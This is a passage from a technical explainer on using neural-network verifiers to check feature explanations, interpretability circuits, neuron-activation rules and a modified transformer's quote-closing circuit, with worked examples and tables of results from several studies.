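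The explanation also depends on ε. For the small network at (0, 0) with c = 1.5, no feature has to stay fixed if ε is below 0.75, because the score can't reach 0. From 0.75 up to 1.5 the explanation is {x₁}, and from 1.5 on it is {x₁, x₂}, if the inputs may leave the original square. Each answer is correct for its ε, but a user who sees only one may draw the wrong conclusion. An empty explanation, for example, means only that the prediction is robust at that ε, and the features may still matter. The VeriX paper suggests showing several values of ε at once by colouring each pixel according to the largest ε at which it is still free.

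The order of the features can matter even more. For a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban obtained explanations averaging 852 pixels with VeriX's order and 287 with their own, for the same predictions and the same ε. Their order ranks pixels by their effect on the margin over the rival classes. VeriX+ ranks them by their effect on the predicted class's score alone, and its order gave explanations of almost the same size as theirs here. A single minimal explanation is therefore weak evidence about which features the network relies on. Features that can flip the class on their own are safer evidence, because they appear in every explanation whatever the order.

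The last problem is that free features vary independently. At (−0.4, 0), the small network changes its answer only where x₁ is at least 0.5 and |x₂| is at least 0.9. If such combinations never occur in practice, neither feature needs to stay fixed, but the algorithm fixes one of them anyway. The VeriX paper addresses this by choosing an ε small enough for counterexamples to look like real data. Each pixel then stays close to its original value, but the pixels may still change in a pattern that no camera would produce. Users who know which combinations are possible can add them to the query as linear constraints, though nobody knows how to write these constraints for images. Because a guarantee for the whole box covers all the realistic inputs in it, unrealistic ones can make an explanation longer than necessary but can't make it false.

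## Checking claims about a network's internal parts

Researchers who study a network's internals try to identify which components, such as neurons or convolutional filters, produce a behaviour, whereas a robust explanation identifies the input features behind a prediction. They look for a circuit, a subset of the components that accounts for the behaviour on its own. A program usually finds one by removing components one at a time, leaving out those whose removal hardly changes the output.

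The later layers still need a value for each removed component, so the program has to supply one. Researchers call this patching. Zero patching supplies 0, mean patching supplies the component's average over a data set, and other methods copy the component's value on a different input.

In the small network, if x₁ is between −0.25 and 0.25 and x₂ is between 0.5 and 1, the second neuron's pre-activation, x₁ − x₂, lies between −1.25 and −0.25, so h₂ is 0 throughout this smaller box. Zero patching the neuron changes nothing there, so neuron 1 alone is a circuit that reproduces the score exactly. On the full box, h₂ reaches 2 at (1, −1), so zero patching changes the score by up to 2. Mean patching replaces h₂ with its average over the full box, 1/3, which makes the circuit off by 1/3 everywhere in the smaller box and by up to 5/3 in the full one. A claim about a circuit therefore needs to include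 both a set of inputs and a patching method.

Most discovery methods compare the circuit with the network only at sampled inputs. Suppose the samples are (0, 0.1), (−0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6). Neuron 2 is off at all three, so a circuit containing only neuron 1 matches the network exactly at these samples. But if each coordinate may change by up to 0.2, the first sample can become (0.2, −0.1), where h₂ is 0.3 and the circuit's score is wrong by 0.3.

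### Two networks in one query

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to rule out such errors. A verifier answers questions about one network, while this comparison involves two, so they combine the two into one:

1. Place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and give both the same input.
2. In the copy, fix every component outside the circuit to its patching value.
3. Ask the verifier whether the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ anywhere in the input set.

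If the verifier proves that they don't, the circuit is input-robust.

The doubled network can be harder to bound than the original. For the small network on the full box, the difference between the two scores is h₁ + h₂ − h₁′, where h₁′ is the copy of h₁. The true maximum is 2 because h₁ and h₁′ are always equal, but a relaxation that treats each neuron separately lets them differ. At (1, −1), where z₁ is 0, it allows h₁ = 1 and h₁′ = 0, so the bound is 3. The verifier then has to split to find the exact maximum. On the smaller box both neurons are stable, so the bound is exact without a split.

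A fixed patching value such as 0 may never occur when the network runs. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, patching robustness, which covers a range of realistic values. The circuit receives a fixed input x, while the full network receives an input z that can vary over a box. Each component outside the circuit takes the value it has in the full network on z. The verifier must prove that, for every z in the box, the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's normal output at x.

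In this example, the circuit is neuron 1 and x = (0, 0.75). If z varies over the smaller box, the copied value of h₂ is always 0 and the score doesn't change. If z varies over the full box, h₂ can be anything from 0 to 2, so the score can be off by 2.

Adding a third branch allows one query to check both guarantees. One branch supplies the patching values, one computes the network's normal output, and one runs the circuit.

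### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "small" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four notions:

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal breaks it.
- A locally minimal circuit breaks if any single component is removed.
- A subset-minimal circuit breaks if any group of components is removed.
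- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of all working circuits.

(Subset-minimal and cardinally minimal circuits correspond to minimal and smallest robust explanations.)

Their example uses exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and the network combines six components with XOR:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0.

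Equal components cancel, so the output is x₂. A circuit works if it also outputs x₂ for all four inputs.

| Circuit | Strongest notion it meets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ to v₆ | quasi-minimal | Removing v₁ breaks it, but removing v₆ does not |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | locally minimal | Every single removal breaks it, but v₁ works alone |
| v₂, v₄ | subset-minimal | Neither component works alone, but v₁ would be smaller |
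| v₁ | cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works |

The circuit v₁ to v₅ is locally minimal as well as quasi-minimal, because removing any one of the five breaks it. Hadad and colleagues mistakenly give it as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal.

### Searching for circuits

The simplest algorithm makes one pass through the components, usually from the last layer to the first, and works like the deletion algorithm for input features. A more thorough version repeats this until a pass removes nothing. A faster version uses binary search. It puts the components in a fixed order and tries to remove the first half together, then tries more if that works or fewer if it fails.

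| Algorithm | Queries for n components | Queries for n = 34 | Guarantee | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | at most 6 | quasi-minimal | all six components |
| One pass | n | 34 | passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Repeated passes | up to n(n + 1)/2 | at most 595 | locally minimal | v₁ to v₅ |

None of the three finds the single component that would be enough, because adding a component can break a circuit. Here, v₁ works alone but fails when v₂ is added. The deletion algorithm for input features doesn't have this problem, because fixing more features never breaks a robust explanation.

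If adding components never breaks a working circuit, a single pass gives a subset-minimal one. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never breaks a working circuit when three conditions hold. First, the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust. Second, the patching box must contain the input box. Third, if different components take their values from different inputs in the patching box, some single input in that box must produce the same combination of values.

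The last condition is demanding, and the small network violates it on the full box, where h₁ and h₂ can each be 2 but never at the same input. To see why the condition matters, suppose a network subtracts the outputs of two identical neurons, so the result is always 0. If both neurons copy their values from another input, the result is still 0, so the empty circuit works. If only one does, the values no longer cancel, so a circuit with one neuron fails.

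Under the same three conditions, the hitting-set method for features can also find the smallest circuit. The program collects small blocking sets (groups of components whose removal breaks the network) instead of contrastive sets. The size of their smallest hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any working circuit.

### Sampled and verified circuits

Hadad and colleagues tested these methods with α,β-CROWN on four networks, allowing at most 45 seconds of branch and bound for most queries. Each circuit had to match the network around three test images. For the three classifiers, these images came from one class, and only the score of the correct class had to stay within δ. The table compares circuits from a single pass with zero patching. The sampled version checked only the three images, while the verified version checked a box around each. "Robust" is the share of sampled circuits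 that also passed the verified check.

| Network and ε | Components | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Verified: size | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Digits, 0.01 | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs, 0.001 | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing, 0.005 | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

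Sampling took less than a second per circuit. The verified circuits are robust by construction and only slightly larger, so on these networks the main cost of a guarantee is computing time. (The rates leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the check of a sampled circuit ran out of time.)

Hadad and colleagues found that about 74% of the sampled circuits for CIFAR-10 were robust with ε = 0.007. This result doesn't support their claim that even infinitesimal changes to the input break sampled circuits. Because a ReLU network is continuous, a circuit that is strictly within the tolerance at one input stays within it for small enough changes.

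The size of the box strongly affects the size of the verified circuits. For the digit network, they grew from 14.5 neurons at ε = 0.005 to 28.8 of 34 at ε = 0.05. None of the sampled circuits was robust at the larger ε. The larger verified circuits explain little because they contain most of the network. Some of their neurons may also be unnecessary, since the algorithm can remove a neuron only if the verifier finishes its proof in time.

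The result also depends on δ and on which outputs are compared. A tolerance of 2 on the correct class's score doesn't guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the digit circuits to keep half the original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, and the average verified circuit had 12 neurons.

The next table shows the results for patching, where the image stays fixed and the values outside the circuit come from a box around that image.

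| Network | Zero patching: size, robust | Mean patching: size, robust | Verified: size | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46% | 64.1, 33% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| Digits | 20.0, 58% | 19.2, 56% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| Traffic signs | 32.6, 38% | 33.4, 41% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8, 57% | 5.4, 63% | 5.4 | 176 s |

The verified digit circuits are smaller than the others, even though their guarantee covers infinitely many patching values. This can happen because the patching values come from inputs close to the original image, so they are close to the values they replace, while zero or the mean may be far away. If the patching box shrinks to a single point, the copied values equal the original ones and every circuit passes, even an empty one. In one rare case, the search for circuits with both guarantees returned an empty circuit. A patching guarantee over a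 small box is therefore weak evidence that the components outside the circuit don't matter.

The hitting-set method took the longest. For each of 50 digit images, the program made thousands of queries to look for blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some circuits from a single pass were as small as the lower bound, and the verifier confirmed that some of the hitting sets worked as circuits. Binary search was the fastest method but left larger circuits.

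### Rules about which neurons are on

Researchers used verifiers to prove rules about neuron states before anyone verified circuits. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) look for rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the output has this property", with no condition on the other neurons. Such a rule applies to the unchanged network, but only for inputs that produce the stated on/off pattern, whereas a circuit is tested by replacing the components outside it with patching values.

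For the small network with c = 1.5, the rule "if both neurons are off, the class is A" is true because the score is then 1.5. The rule needs both conditions. If only neuron 2 has to be off, for example, the input (1, 1) meets the condition but has a score of −0.5.

Gopinath and colleagues find rules in two ways. The first starts from the full activation pattern of one input. The program removes the activation constraints on whole layers, beginning with the last, until the property no longer holds. It then removes the constraints on single neurons in the layer where this happened. The number of verifier calls is at most the number of layers plus the size of the largest layer. The resulting rule describes a convex set of inputs, but the set is often tiny.

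The second way uses data and constrains only one layer. The program records which neurons in that layer are on for many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from these states. Each path through the tree that leads to only one output is a candidate rule, which a verifier can try to prove. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program adds conditions to the rule that all the data matching it satisfy.

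On an ACAS Xu network, a candidate rule for "clear of conflict" covered 109,417 of 384,221 known inputs. The proof succeeded only after the program strengthened the rule, and the version used in a later proof fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The candidate's coverage is therefore a poor guide to how many inputs the proved rule covers.

Such rules can break a long proof into two shorter ones. To show that every input in a box gets a certain output, one can prove that every input in the box satisfies the rule and that the rule implies the output. For one property, this cut Reluplex's time from 31 minutes to 7. Gopinath and colleagues also used rules to find facts about the network that aviation experts could assess. At one fixed distance and set of angles, the network's advice was "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft, and the experts confirmed that this was valid and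 new to them.

A rule about on and off states can miss much of a class. With c = 1.5, class A fills about 86% of the small network's square, but the rule above covers only the left-hand triangle, 25% of the square. A rule with other thresholds, "if h₁ and h₂ are both at most 0.7, the class is A", is also true and covers 60%. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that finds rules with such thresholds and passes them to Marabou.

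The tool first tries to prove a rule on a box around all the matching data, which limits both the inputs and the layer's values. If this fails, it fixes the layer's values to those of a single matching input, and if that fails too, it fixes the input itself. The last check always succeeds, but it covers only one input, so users need to know which step proved the rule.

### Patterns for a whole class

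*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) builds one pattern per class, using neurons from all layers. The pattern includes a neuron as "on" or "off" if it is in that state for at least a chosen share of the class's training images. With a share of 100%, the pattern for the digit 1 matched 1,124 of 1,135 test images of that digit, but also eight images of other digits. With 99%, more neurons qualified, so the pattern was stricter. It matched 959 images of the digit 1 (84%) and no images of other digits.

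Marabou proved that the network assigns every input with the stricter pattern to class 1, however far the input is from any training image. An ordinary robustness proof covers only a small box, and Geng and colleagues found that no test image lay in the boxes around training images that a verifier could handle. They also proved that no input can match the stricter patterns of two different digits. They propose such a pattern as a possible machine-checkable definition of a digit. This seems too strong, because the proof only establishes which class the network assigns, and an image that matches the pattern may look nothing like a 1.

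Many of the neurons in these patterns are unnecessary. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, drop each neuron in turn if Marabou can still prove the rule without it. They also tried a version based on random sampling, which calls the verifier less often. For the digit 0, in a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the results were:

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier calls | Test images of the digit covered |
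|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern from the data | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Dropping neurons one at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| With random sampling | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |

Dropping neurons makes a rule cover more inputs, but a rule with 480 conditions is still hard for a person to read. VGG-19, a large image classifier, has 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers alone. Geng and colleagues could only estimate which of these neurons mattered, because no verifier could check the rules.

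### Where the pieces end

Most research on circuits now concerns transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Several of their operations are not piecewise linear:

- Softmax turns attention scores into weights using exponentials.
- Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on the input.
- Smooth activation functions such as GELU replace ReLU and have no point where they switch off.
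- An attention score multiplies two quantities, a query and a key, which both depend on the input.

A transformer therefore has no activation regions on which it computes an exact affine map.

Verifiers can still bound such networks by enclosing each curve between two lines, as CROWN does for an unstable ReLU. Splitting a ReLU at 0 makes both halves exact, but splitting a curve only narrows the gap between the lines. Branch and bound can therefore prove properties that hold with some margin, but it may never settle a borderline case.

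Products are particularly hard to bound. Any linear function that stays below the product x₁x₂ on the small network's whole square is at most −1 at the centre, where the product is 0, because the product is −1 at two opposite corners. Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the major remaining challenges for verifiers, and α,β-CROWN left many of the vision-transformer queries in the 2026 competition unsolved.

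### A three-edge circuit for closing quotes

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) avoids these operations by changing the network and restricting the claim to a finite list of prompts. The model is a transformer about the size of GPT-2 small, and its task is to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. It has 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

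| Original part | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Softmax | Sparsemax, a piecewise-linear function that sets many attention weights to exactly 0 |
| GELU | LeakyReLU, which has a small slope below 0 |
| 25 layer normalisations | Fixed affine maps, merged into the neighbouring weights |
| Query–key scoring in two attention heads | Short programs that choose positions from the identity and position of the tokens |
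| The two heads' remaining weights | New values, trained until the model was right on every prompt in the list |

These changes only slightly reduced the model's general ability to predict text. Sparsemax and LeakyReLU raised the average loss from 3.134 to 3.197, and removing normalisation raised it to 3.206. Installing and adjusting the two programs raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, from 24.7 to 25.6.

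The final circuit has three edges: from the token embeddings to the first layer's feed-forward block, from there to one of the program heads, and from that head to the output. Everything else contributes zero. For a list of 1,280 different prompts, half of them needing each kind of mark, Somani proved four properties:

1. The circuit chooses the same mark as a simple reference program on every prompt.
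2. The choice stays the same between listed prompts that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task.
3. Each edge is necessary. Deleting any one of them changes the choice on 640 prompts.
4. The choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's last internal vector changes by up to 0.01.

Only the last property covers infinitely many cases. The two scores are an affine function of this vector, so the largest safe change is the chosen mark's lead divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights. The smallest value of this limit across all the prompts was 0.015.

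The other properties can be checked by calculating each prompt's result exactly. For a given prompt, the program head's choice of positions is fixed, and the sign of each LeakyReLU's input determines which affine piece applies. The verifier computed everything with exact fractions in 67 seconds, without search. Somani acknowledges that going through the list of prompts is enough to compare the circuit's choices with the reference program's.

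The proof doesn't apply to the original model, to the whole modified model or to prompts outside the list. It also covers only the choice between two tokens, although a language model normally chooses from its whole vocabulary. Somani reports a counterexample on a short artificial input outside the list.

The three-edge circuit is only one of the modified model's mechanisms for closing quotations. With both program heads removed, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, the same number as when those heads were removed before Somani installed the programs. Training changed only weights inside those heads, so it could not have created the backup mechanism.

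Somani built the circuit this way because searching for an exact one had failed. For a similar task with brackets, one circuit was exact on all 512 prompts used to find it but failed on one of 256 new prompts. The next attempt had no errors on 512 new prompts, but only because it kept all 144 heads. A 17-edge circuit for quotation marks also failed on one of 512 new prompts.

Verifying a much smaller transformer took fewer changes. Somani proved the same four kinds of property in a model with about 8,000 parameters without replacing any attention heads. The model already used piecewise-linear replacements for softmax, GELU and normalisation, and each of the two tasks had only 128 possible inputs.

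Researchers can also leave a circuit unchanged and train a small ReLU network to imitate it. A solver can then compare the imitation with a program proposed as an explanation of the circuit. Somani tried this on circuits from an earlier study of sparse transformers. For the quotation-mark circuit, the proposed program was right on every example used to select it, but the solver found a three-token input on which the program gave the wrong mark. For the bracket circuit, the solver proved that the program and the imitation agree on every input in a bounded set. That proof applies to the original circuit only on inputs where the imitation is known to match it.
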